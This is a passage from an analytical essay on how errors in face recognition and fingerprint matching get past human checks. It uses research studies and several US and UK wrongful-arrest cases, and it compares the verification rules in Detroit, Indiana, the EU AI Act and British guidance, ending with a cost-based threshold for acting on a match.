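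These experiments may make human checking look less useful than it is, because their measure of accuracy counts a wrongly rejected match and a wrongly accepted one as equally bad. A police force might be willing to lose ten leads to avoid arresting one innocent man, so a cautious checker could be worth having even if he lowers the average accuracy. The system can also help people catch errors they tend to overlook. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that it helps them catch impostors when impostors are rare, as they are at most borders.

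### When a person and a program do better together

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, found that an examiner and an algorithm together could do better than either alone. Their test had 20 difficult pairs of faces. Examiners had up to three months to study the pairs and rated each on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed different people to certain that it showed the same person. The researchers rescaled the algorithm's scores and averaged them with an examiner's ratings. According to *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (UNSW, 2018), an account by members of the team, one examiner combined with the leading algorithm reached perfect accuracy on the test.

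Averaging helps because the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes. Suppose ratings run from −3 for different people to +3 for the same person. For two similar strangers, the algorithm wrongly gives +1, while the examiner notices that their ears are shaped differently and gives −2. The average is −0.5, which correctly indicates different people. For a man who lost a lot of weight between two photographs, the examiner wrongly gives −1 and the algorithm gives +3. The average is +1, which correctly indicates the same person.

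If the examiner had seen the algorithm's +1 first, he might have rated the strangers 0 instead of −2. The average would then have been +0.5, wrongly indicating a match. Howard and colleagues make the same point about real casework and suggest that an examiner could judge without seeing the algorithm's result and a third party could combine the two.

Having people judge before they see the system's answer isn't enough if they also make the final decision. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment did this, and most were still less accurate than the system. They had to decide when to defer to it, whereas Phillips and colleagues combined the ratings by a fixed rule. Hua and colleagues also tested ordinary people who had a few seconds per pair, while Phillips and colleagues tested professionals who had months.

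Perfect accuracy on 20 pairs doesn't mean that the combination never fails. The test pairs also didn't come from searches in which the leading algorithm had picked a stranger out of a huge gallery. In those cases the algorithm has already made a wrong match, so when its judgment is averaged with the examiner's, only the examiner's is likely to correct the error.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a picture of it to the FBI. The FBI's computer compared it with the prints of tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had served in the army.

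An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. The FBI arrested him in May and held him for two weeks, during which a fourth, court-appointed expert also confirmed the match. Then the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

The US Justice Department's inspector general found in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that the two prints were unusually alike, and that searching so many people's prints had made such a coincidence more likely. But the inspector general also found faults in how the examiners worked. After seeing Mayfield's print, they began to find matching features in the blurred print from Madrid, and counted those features as evidence. They explained one clear difference as a second touch of a finger on the bag.

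Under the FBI's procedure at the time, a verifier knew that a colleague had already made an identification. The Spanish police told the FBI in April that the print didn't match, but the FBI's examiners defended their conclusion instead of starting again. Mayfield was a convert to Islam and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The first examiner didn't know this when he made the match, but the inspector general thought that learning it may later have made the FBI slower to doubt the match.

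### What a blind second examination can catch

In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided. The best-known evidence on what this could achieve comes from *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Bradford Ulery and colleagues. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The pairs from different people came from searches of the FBI's database, so they included close non-matches like Mayfield's.

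The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people six times, in about 0.1% of comparisons. They wrongly excluded prints from the same person in 7.5%. No two examiners made the same false match, although about 20 others had looked at each pair. A second examiner checking independently would therefore have caught all six false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

If four examiners each had a 0.1% chance of a false match and erred independently, all four would accept the same wrong print about once in a trillion comparisons, yet four did so in Mayfield's case. The six false matches in Ulery and colleagues' test seem to have been individual mistakes that other examiners rarely repeat. In Mayfield's case, the print itself was misleading, and the later examiners knew what the earlier ones had decided.

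Blind verification removes only the second of these problems. A blind verifier might still have been fooled by the resemblance, but he would have had less reason to explain away the differences. Making him mark the features of the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's would also have helped, because he could not then have "found" features in the blurred print just because he had seen them in the clear one.

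Knowing about a case can change experts' minds even about prints they have already judged. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) tested this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that he had matched in earlier casework, and falsely told him it was the wrongly matched pair from the Mayfield case. Only one of the five still called his pair a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said he couldn't tell. Five examiners are too few to estimate an error rate, and few real cases come with such a strong hint, but training didn't protect these experts from it.

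A laboratory has to mix exclusions and undecided cases in with the identifications it sends for a second opinion. Otherwise the verifier knows what the first examiner decided as soon as the prints arrive, even if the first examiner's name is left off the form. The same applies to face matches. A European rule requires two people to confirm some of them separately, but both can still know the computer's result.

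### Witnesses who see the best wrong match

After a face search, American police often put the candidate's photograph in a lineup and ask a witness whether the culprit is there. If the software picked an innocent person who resembles the culprit, the same resemblance can mislead the witness. So the lineup isn't a fully independent check, even though the witness saw the crime.

Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. A student first studied a photograph of a "suspect", then sorted eight other pictures until the suspect's were separated from other people's. After a minute's break, the student looked at six lineup photographs, one at a time. One showed either the suspect or the most similar stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five showed *fillers*, people the police would know to be innocent.

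| Gallery that supplied the stranger | Chose the stranger | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Choosers' average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% | 5.4 |
| 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% | 6.2 |

In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than anyone else. Students picked the stranger about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller galleries, and 2.4 times as often with the largest.

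When the right person was in the lineup, about 55% of students chose him. A witness's choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 if an innocent suspect would have come from the gallery of 500, but only 2.7 if he would have come from the gallery of 24,000. Police who give a witness's choice the same weight in both cases will overrate the match from the larger gallery. Indiana now bars police from holding a lineup based only on a face search, which would have prevented some of the wrongful arrests that Argueta and colleagues list.

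The paper's results only partly support another claim in its abstract, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong choices. Confidence was significantly higher with 24,000 photographs than with 5,000, but not significantly higher than with 500, and it fell slightly between 500 and 5,000. The averages also include students who chose a filler (about two-thirds of those who chose anyone in the 24,000 condition), so they don't show how confident students were when they picked the innocent suspect. Students who chose someone from a lineup that contained the right person were more confident than any of these groups, at 7.5 out of 10, so confidence was still somewhat informative.

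The finding about wrong choices is stronger but depends on few faces. The experiment had only eight suspects, six of them in the lineups from the largest gallery, so around 17 students saw each of those six strangers. One or two unusually close look-alikes could account for much of the rise to 20%. The researchers also added the largest gallery in a second round, with new students and two new suspects, so some of the difference may come from those changes rather than from the gallery's size.

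Real witnesses differ from these students in ways that could raise or lower the error. A victim may have seen the culprit for a few frightening seconds, weeks earlier. The suspects were all Black men, and most of the students may have had less practice recognizing Black faces, although the researchers didn't record the students' race. Many students relied on hair and sometimes rejected genuine pictures of the suspect because his hairstyle had changed. Police galleries are also far larger than 24,000. Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as galleries grow. That is likely, but the jump between 5,000 and 24,000 is too irregular to predict how much worse.

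### A second opinion from someone who has seen the first

Volunteers on iNaturalist, a website for records of wild plants and animals, check each other's identifications. A record can become "research grade", which makes it available to many scientific projects, when at least two people have named the species and more than two-thirds of them agree. The photographer counts as one of these people, and can accept a name that the site's software suggests from the picture. The second person sees that name and can agree with one click, so both identifications may come from a single guess by the software.

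Suppose that the software names a certain kind of beetle wrongly in ten photographs out of 100, and the photographers accept every suggestion. If the second person had to name the beetle without help, he might repeat two of the ten errors and confirm 81 of the 90 right names. About 2% of the research-grade records would then be wrong. If seeing the name leads him to accept six of the errors and 86 of the right names, the figure is nearly 7%. (All these numbers are invented.)

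The rule does make mistakes easy to reverse. If two people agree and a third disagrees, exactly two-thirds agree, which isn't enough, and the record loses its grade. But somebody has to look again, and volunteers searching for records that need help usually don't see the ones that already have the grade. iNaturalist could measure how much the first identification influences the second by hiding it from a random sample of second identifiers and comparing their rate of agreement with that of second identifiers who saw it.

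## What happened when people acted on one match, and what do the rules now require?

Police in the United States and Britain have arrested innocent people after face recognition software suggested their names. In the known cases, somebody usually checked the match before the arrest, but mostly by looking again at the same resemblance. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a time card or a text message, could have cleared several of these people within days.

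Five cases show the pattern. Most of the published detail comes from the arrested people's own lawyers, and the police dispute some of it.

| Person arrested | Picture searched | What came back | Checks before the arrest | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Dim still, face partly hidden by a cap | Ninth of 243 candidates | Examiner and supervisor; lineup shown to a security contractor | About 30 hours |
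| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | Probably a phone photograph of a screen | "93% match" | Lineup shown to a restaurant manager; number-plate search | Overnight |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville | Film from a car park | "85 percent match" | Lineups shown to a witness and his brother | 86 days |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland | Still from a bank's camera | A name and photograph | Detectives compared the pictures | Six months |
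| Alvi Choudhury, England | Still from a security camera | A possible match | Officers reviewed the match | Nearly 10 hours |

### The ninth candidate of 243

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras filmed him from above, in a baseball cap that shaded his face. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched for him in a gallery of about 49 million pictures, including driving-licence photographs and mugshots. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, sets out the results. One program listed 243 candidates, with an expired licence photograph of Williams in ninth place. A second program also listed 243 candidates from the same gallery, but Williams was not among them. Neither program listed his current licence photograph, which was in the gallery too. A search of the FBI's pictures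 returned no candidates.

The second program's list left Williams out, which was evidence in his favour. Suppose, using invented figures, that with a picture this poor a program lists the right man 60% of the time, and lists 20% of the strangers whom another program has already listed. Williams is then half as likely to be left out if he is the thief (40%) as if he isn't (80%), so his absence halves the odds that he is the thief. But the report the Detroit police received named only Williams, without his score or the other candidates, and the police didn't ask for them.

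In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner said that with a clear picture, the right person was usually among the first 25 candidates on such a list. With a poor one, she would typically compare up to 150 faces with the probe, feature by feature, and she wrote up only the comparisons that produced a lead. Each added comparison is another chance to accept a look-alike. If an examiner wrongly accepts 1% of the strangers the software selected for their resemblance, comparing 150 of them produces at least one wrong lead 78% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). Coulson couldn't say how many faces she compared in this search.

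According to King, she recorded the picture's quality as poor and noted that she couldn't see the man's hairline, ears, eyebrows or jaw properly. A supervisor approved the lead four minutes after receiving it.

The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, describes the next steps. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective failed to arrange a lineup for anyone who had been in the shop. He showed one to a security contractor instead. She had only watched the film, she held a still from it while she looked at the photographs, and another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. When she chose Williams, she was therefore repeating the comparison that the software and the examiner had made, with the same poor picture.

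The lead report carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not give the police grounds for an arrest. When requesting a warrant, the detective called the result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his two small daughters. The officers questioning him realised he was somebody else only the next day, when he held the still beside his face, a comparison they could have made at his front door. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest, and Detroit later paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

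### The "93% match" and the regular customer

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's footage on a computer screen. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, contends that the police used those photographs for their facial recognition search instead of a proper copy of the footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

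It is no longer certain which software produced that figure. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), described searches in FACES, the database that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. The amended complaint says the Jacksonville office had access to several systems, including FACES, but doesn't identify which one returned Dillon as a match.

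The investigating officer had a colleague show six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. The officer also asked for number-plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after.

The ACLU slightly overstates its case when it argues that the manager's choice merely repeated the software's error. In the lineup experiment with students, a witness's choice still added some evidence, though not much when the suspect came from a large gallery. The ACLU also objects that the manager did not see the crime, but she was working that night and had seen the man several times before, so she was in a position to recognise him. The main problem is that she called him a regular customer. If she was right, he almost certainly didn't live 300 miles away, as the man she picked did, so her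 own evidence counted against her choice.

The plate search was the only check that didn't depend on Dillon's face, and it came back negative. That result was weaker evidence than it may appear, since a visitor could have come in another car or by a road without a camera. The officer left the search out of his warrant application, along with the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, and a phone call in which Dillon denied everything and described a scar from his hairline to his nose.

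The police could have made stronger checks. The man in the film had not ordered at the counter, so the ACLU believes that he used an app or a website. If so, McDonald's probably had his phone number, email address or payment details, which could have led the police to him and cleared Dillon. Older film of the regular customer might have given them a better picture, and phone records could have shown where Dillon was. The police had time for these checks, because eight months passed between the match and the arrest.

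Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. According to Biometric Update, text messages showing an ordinary working day persuaded prosecutors he was innocent. They dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

### Arrests far from the crime

Richardson's case also began in Jacksonville, where a man bought a car in a grocery shop's car park in April 2025 and then learned that it was stolen. Software returned Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85 percent match". Reason reports that investigators showed lineups to the buyer and his brother, and mentions no other step to identify the seller. The brothers' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same resemblance could mislead both of them and they may well have discussed what the seller looked like.

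Richardson's time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

Where a suspect lives affects the base rate. About 1.5 million people live nearest to Jacksonville, and about 300 million live in the rest of the country. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people who sell stolen cars in Jacksonville come from the local group. Before the search, any one local person is then about 1,800 times as likely to be the seller as any one person from elsewhere. A match to a man in Charlotte would have to be about 1,800 times as strong as a match to a local man to make him equally likely to be the seller. A large gallery includes many distant people, but each of them is still just as unlikely to be the seller.

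A mistaken match can also lead to a longer time in jail when the person is arrested in another state. Robert Williams, who lived near Detroit, was home the next day. Kimberlee Williams (no reported relation to Robert) and Richardson spent weeks or months in jail awaiting extradition.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland. In 2019 and 2020 a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent a picture of the impersonator to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Nobody told the police who had made the search or how.

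Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, describe how this one match came to look like several. The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition had identified Williams. He wrote to police in the other two counties only that the woman was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Three police forces then seemed to agree, like the several copies of the morning paper in Wittgenstein's example. Their only check was to compare the two women's pictures themselves.

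The police did not follow up a fraudulent cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts. They also did not check Williams's social media posts, whose location tags would have placed her in Oklahoma. They arrested her in June 2021 when she accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base, and released her in December.

Yu and Wessler list three other people whom police arrested for crimes far from home, apparently without asking whether they could have been there. One is Dillon. The others are Randal Quran Reid, arrested in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant, and Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota.

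Alvi Choudhury lived in Southampton, about 100 miles from the burglary in Milton Keynes for which police arrested him. According to Gould, his solicitor, the photograph that matched was taken more than four years before the crime, and the police had it only because they had wrongly arrested Choudhury once before. One force requested the arrest and another carried it out, so the arresting officers were acting on another force's conclusion. As in Robert Williams's case, the officers who came to interview him quickly saw that he wasn't the man in the picture.

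### A number plate that nobody read

A second look is a much better check on a number plate than on a face. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a US federal appeals court decision, concerned Denise Green, who was driving her Lexus home one night in 2009 when a camera on a police car misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. The misread number belonged to a stolen lorry. The camera's operators radioed it without confirming that it matched her plate. Another officer followed Green's car and stopped behind it at a red light, but did not read the whole plate. Several officers then pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They let her go after about 20 minutes.

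The camera misread one character in a blurred picture. In good light, an officer a few metres away could have read the plate himself and seen that it differed from the number on the stolen list. His reading would have been close to an independent check, whereas someone taking a second look at a face match can be fooled by the same resemblance that produced the match. The Lexus also looked nothing like the lorry. The appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the officer who stopped Green had acted reasonably.

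### How many wrongful arrests are there?

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a face search. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The 15 don't include Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a face search returned him as a match with a low score. He maintains that the match was false, but says he never received the records he needed to challenge it.

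The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Of the 12 arrests for which the ACLU gives the month of disclosure, half took 11 months or more to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years. A case could also stay hidden for good if the person arrested never learns that a face search led to the arrest. In Williams's case, the Maryland police didn't tell the court about the search that had led them to her.

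Fifteen wrongful arrests don't show how often a face search leads to one, because nobody publishes the national number of searches or how many of the matches were right. Fifteen would be 1.5% of the total if American police had made 1,000 arrests after such searches, but only 0.015% if they had made 100,000. Detroit's police do report their searches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives nine in one recent year, one of which produced a lead, but the figures don't show whether that lead was correct.

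The cases can't show how much the software added to the risk either. Witnesses picked innocent people from lineups long before face recognition existed, and some of these investigations might have gone wrong without it. A fair comparison would need the outcomes of investigations into similar crimes, with and without a face search.

It's also hard to tell from the list how much racial bias in the software matters. Most of the people on it are Black, and many programs produce more false matches for Black people. But all nine Detroit searches were for Black men. If police search mainly for Black suspects, most false matches will be to Black people even if the program is equally accurate for every group.

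The cases show how a wrong match gets past the people who are supposed to catch it. The same failure happened in different cities with different programs, so it doesn't depend on one poor product or one careless officer.

### The police's reply

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called the case "a people problem" and said that the Jacksonville Beach officer had misused its results. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office replied that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that only the officer who wrongly decided he had grounds for an arrest was liable. The office had required Jacksonville Beach to send its officers for training before they used the system.

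The office's training materials described the results as leads that need independent investigation, but they left the decision about a match to the user without a procedure for making it. The Jacksonville Beach officer hadn't run the search and, as far as the ACLU knows, never saw the list of candidates. A sergeant at another agency sent him a message calling the result a "93% match". The sheriff's reply may settle who is legally responsible, but any estimate of the risk of a wrongful arrest has to include the people who pass the result on and act on it.

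T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, made a similar defence in 2025, saying that if an officer came to him with nothing but a face match, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Richardson was arrested after that remark and spent 86 days in custody, until May 2026. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided the case, and its detectives did also have the two lineups. A rule that requires only some evidence beyond a match allows this kind of arrest.

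Police also argue that the searches find offenders they would otherwise miss. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit's police still defend the software as a source of leads in violent crimes and home invasions. London's Metropolitan Police credited its live cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts.

The London figures show that live cameras help police catch people, but they don't address the concern about searches with old film. With a live camera, an officer can question the person on the spot. None of the five arrests in the table began that way. The London figures also don't show how many of the people arrested would have been found without cameras. A wrong lead from old film does little harm if detectives test it before they act, so the argument over such searches depends largely on what the police must do between the match and the arrest.

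### What each rule asks for

Some of the rules are laws, and some are policies that a police force writes for itself and can usually change. They also differ in whether they require new evidence or only another opinion about the same picture.

| Rule | Status | What it requires beyond the match |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach's order | Police policy | The force's "own identity determination" |
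| Detroit's directives | Police policy that a court can enforce until June 2028 | Independent, reliable evidence |
| Indiana's limit | State law | More than a lineup |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Law, from December 2027 | Confirmation by two people |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | Law, from December 2027 | Police may not rely on the output alone |
| UK police guidance | Professional guidance | Further investigation |
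| Western Australia's trial | Police procedure | An officer speaks to the person |

Jacksonville Beach's order was already in place when its officer investigated Dillon. The order barred officers from acting solely on a search result but did not specify what else they needed. The ACLU points out that an officer could treat a lineup as the force's own determination, which is roughly what happened in Dillon's case.

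### Detroit's demand for independent evidence

Detroit agreed to its rules when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit, without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the new police directives and lets the court enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the police may not propose changes that weaken the agreement's protections.

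Officers may now search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and the most serious home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead. Before an arrest, the police must have evidence, such as DNA or phone records, that is independent of both the face match and any lineup, and two senior officers must approve in writing.

The directives also bar police from going straight from a match to a photo lineup. A supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect must present the photographs one at a time. The directives also ban pictures "derived from facial recognition" from lineups. That ban might not have helped Williams, because the detective used his current licence photograph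 rather than the expired one the software had returned. There was no other evidence against him, so the requirement for such evidence would have helped.

Under these rules the police couldn't have searched for the man who stole the watches, because shoplifting isn't on the list of crimes. The same goes for Richardson's stolen car and the bank withdrawals in Maryland. Going by the published accounts, even if the police had made those searches, the requirement for independent evidence would have ruled out the arrests of Robert Williams, Dillon and Richardson.

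Kimberlee Williams's case would have been harder to stop, because the rule applies only when detectives know that a lead came from face recognition, and police in two of the Maryland counties had heard just that somebody "recognized" her. A force could reduce this risk by asking where every identification came from before treating it as evidence.

When Detroit's police use face recognition, they must attach the lead report to any warrant request. The report shows the search picture, lists its defects, and includes a warning that any result is false if the culprit isn't in the gallery. A judge who saw all this in Robert Williams's case might have refused the warrant. But the directives don't set a minimum strength for the independent evidence. A record that puts a suspect somewhere in Detroit on the right day would be independent of his face, but it would fit hundreds of thousands of people.

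Under the restrictions, Detroit's police ran only nine searches in a year, so they must be losing some correct leads along with the wrong ones. Nobody has published an estimate of how many correct leads are lost.

The settlement also required the police to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between 2017 and 2023, and to notify the prosecutor wherever they found no independent evidence. Such an audit can find wrongful arrests that a list based on lawsuits and press reports would miss.

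### Indiana and the European Union

Accounts of Indiana's 2026 law differ. Argueta and colleagues say it bans lineups based only on a face search, while the ACLU says it bans arrests based only on a face search followed by a lineup. Either version would have prevented the arrests of Dillon and Richardson if the police had obeyed it, and probably that of Robert Williams. The difference matters because a witness who picks a look-alike from a lineup may then remember his face as the culprit's, even if the police need more evidence to arrest him. Neither account mentions cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which detectives compared the pictures themselves and held no lineup.

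Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as at a passport gate. Systems for police, border control, migration and asylum are exempt if the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could apply to the uses in which an error does the most harm.

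The article requires the two people to check the match separately, but it allows them to use the same evidence and see the software's answer. Two people approved the lead against Robert Williams, so his case might have passed the two-person rule, depending on whether a four-minute approval of a colleague's finding counts as a separate verification.

Two reviewers can still catch many errors. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people wrongly accepted about 21% of the most similar pairs of strangers as matches. If two reviewers erred independently, both would accept about 4% of those pairs. But some pairs fool more people than others. Suppose half of the pairs each fool 40% of reviewers and the other half fool 2%. The average is still 21%, but both reviewers would accept about 8% of the pairs. Nobody yet knows how well two trained reviewers would do under the EU's rule.

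Article 26(10) comes closer to requiring other evidence. When European police search recorded pictures, they may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person *solely* on the system's output. A witness who picks the suspect from a lineup gives the police something besides the output, so a case like Dillon's could arguably meet the requirement. A court could also decide that a lineup built around the match adds too little to count. Both articles were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

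### Leads in Britain and alerts in Western Australia

British police already have instructions that should have prevented Choudhury's arrest. The College of Policing sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, and its guidance, which Gould cites, treats matches as "investigative leads only". The Home Office also tells police to find other evidence first, but the inspectors found that investigators don't always do so. Choudhury's case, as Gould tells it, is an example, because officers could have asked where he was at the time of the burglary, or compared his current appearance with the film, before they locked him up.

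The law behind the guidance is less specific. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer who arrests somebody without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect them and to believe the arrest is necessary. The Act doesn't specify how much a face match counts towards those grounds, so a court has to decide after the arrest, and one may do so in Choudhury's civil claim.

Western Australia's police could check the live alerts in their 2026 trial more easily, by talking to the people the cameras flagged. A conversation can provide evidence beyond the camera image, such as a name, a driving licence or a fingerprint. An innocent person loses a few minutes instead of spending a night in a cell, though being stopped by the police in public is still unpleasant.

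Police who run a search on recorded footage can't question a passer-by on the spot, but they can often visit a suspect before arresting him. Eight months before his arrest, Dillon offered to let local officers come to his home. Robert Williams and Choudhury went free after officers compared them with the picture in person. A visit wouldn't always work. A close look-alike might also fool the visiting officer, a guilty man might run away, and in an urgent violent case the police may have good reason not to warn the suspect. In the cases of the stolen watches and the restaurant, the police waited months between the match and the arrest, so they had time for a visit and all the other checks they skipped.

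## When is one match enough to act on?

One match is enough when acting on it would do less harm on average than ignoring it. That depends on how likely the match is to be right, and on how much harm would come from acting on a wrong match or ignoring a correct one. The same match may therefore justify questioning someone at a barrier but not arresting them.

Let p be the probability that the match is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong match and M the cost of ignoring a right one. Acting does harm only if the match is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Ignoring the match does harm only if it is right, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

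p > W / (W + M)

The threshold for acting on a match depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives the same rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt must exceed 90% to justify a conviction. In a civil case where both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

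The costs below are invented, and each row has its own unit:

| Action | Cost of a wrong match (W) | Cost of a missed match (M) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a traveller to check documents | A stranger loses ten minutes: 1 | A wanted person walks on: 19 | 5% |
| Log a common bird in a survey | A false record: 1 | A missing record: 1 | 50% |
| Arrest someone for shop theft | An innocent person in a cell: 9 | A thief goes free: 1 | 90% |
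| Unlock a phone | A stranger reads the owner's messages: 9,999 | The owner types a code: 1 | 99.99% |

In Western Australia's trial, about 97% of alerts were right, far more than is needed to justify a document check. At the football stadium described earlier, only about 1% of alerts would be right, so given the harms assumed here, the stewards shouldn't even stop someone because of one alert.

People will disagree about how bad a wrong arrest is compared with a missed thief, but they can often still agree on whether to act. Someone who thinks a wrong arrest is four times as bad needs an 80% probability that the match is correct, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad needs 99%. Neither would act on a match at 70%, and both would act on one at 99.5%. The harm from an arrest also varies from case to case. Robert Williams was home the next day, while Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in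 jail.

For an arrest, p has to be the probability that the person committed the crime. This can be much lower than the probability that the match is correct, as in the Jacksonville case of the copied Facebook photographs.

The law usually lets police arrest someone with less than 90% certainty, since an officer in Britain needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion. One argument for this lower standard is that an arrest helps the police find out more. That argument is weak if they could learn the same thing from a visit or a phone call.

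### When another check is worth making

A further check is worth making only if its result could change the decision and the expected reduction in error justifies the time and resources it takes.

Suppose the police think there is a 70% chance that a man stole a coat. On the costs above, arresting him has an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and leaving him alone one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so they should leave him alone. But they could ask for his phone's location records. Suppose such records would place the thief near the shop 90% of the time and an innocent man 5% of the time. If they place this man there, the probability rises to about 98% and the police arrest him. If they don't, it falls to about 20% and the police drop the lead. The errors that remain are a thief whom the records miss and an innocent man who happened to be nearby:

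expected cost after the check = 0.7 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.205

The check removes about 0.5 of the original 0.7, so it is worth making if its drawbacks are less than half as bad as letting a shop thief go.

Asking a colleague to look at the two faces again would be cheaper but, in this case, useless. If the colleague did as well as Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers did with the most similar strangers, agreement would raise the probability from 70% to 88%, which is still below 90%, and disagreement would lower it. The police would leave the man alone either way. (The second look could still help alongside another check, because the other check would then have less left to prove.)

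An extra check can prevent no more than the expected loss from the best decision without it, and this limit often quickly shows whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a phone opens for its owner on 95% of attempts and for one stranger in a million, and that strangers make one attempt in a hundred. About one unlock in 94 million is for a stranger. Even if each such error causes a loss of 9,999 units, a perfect check could prevent an average loss of only about 0.0001 units per unlock. Asking for a code as well would cause a loss of 1 unit each time, more than 9,000 times what it could prevent.

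If those attempts come from the owner's identical twin, and the phone opens for the twin half the time, only 99.5% of unlocks are by the owner. That is below the required 99.99%, so the owner should use a code instead.

Checking a match can also be the wrong choice because it takes too long. Suppose a station camera matches a passer-by to a missing patient who may be in danger, and the match has a 60% chance of being right. Count the harm of stopping a stranger as 1 and the harm of losing the patient as 1,000. If staff stop the person at once, the expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If they first send the pictures to an examiner, and there is a 30% chance that the person leaves the station before the examiner replies, the expected harm is at least 0.6 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 180, even if the examiner never makes a mistake. Wald's sequential test suits cases in which another look takes little time or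 effort, but a crowded station may allow only one look. Stopping the person is also a check, because staff can ask for a name.

A strict rule can do more harm than good even when it causes no delay. Requiring all ten of Pangelinan and colleagues' face matchers to agree missed up to 72% of the enrolled men in the poorest-quality pictures. That miss rate may be acceptable before an arrest, but it would be far too high in a search for missing patients.

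### A gate that needs no second look

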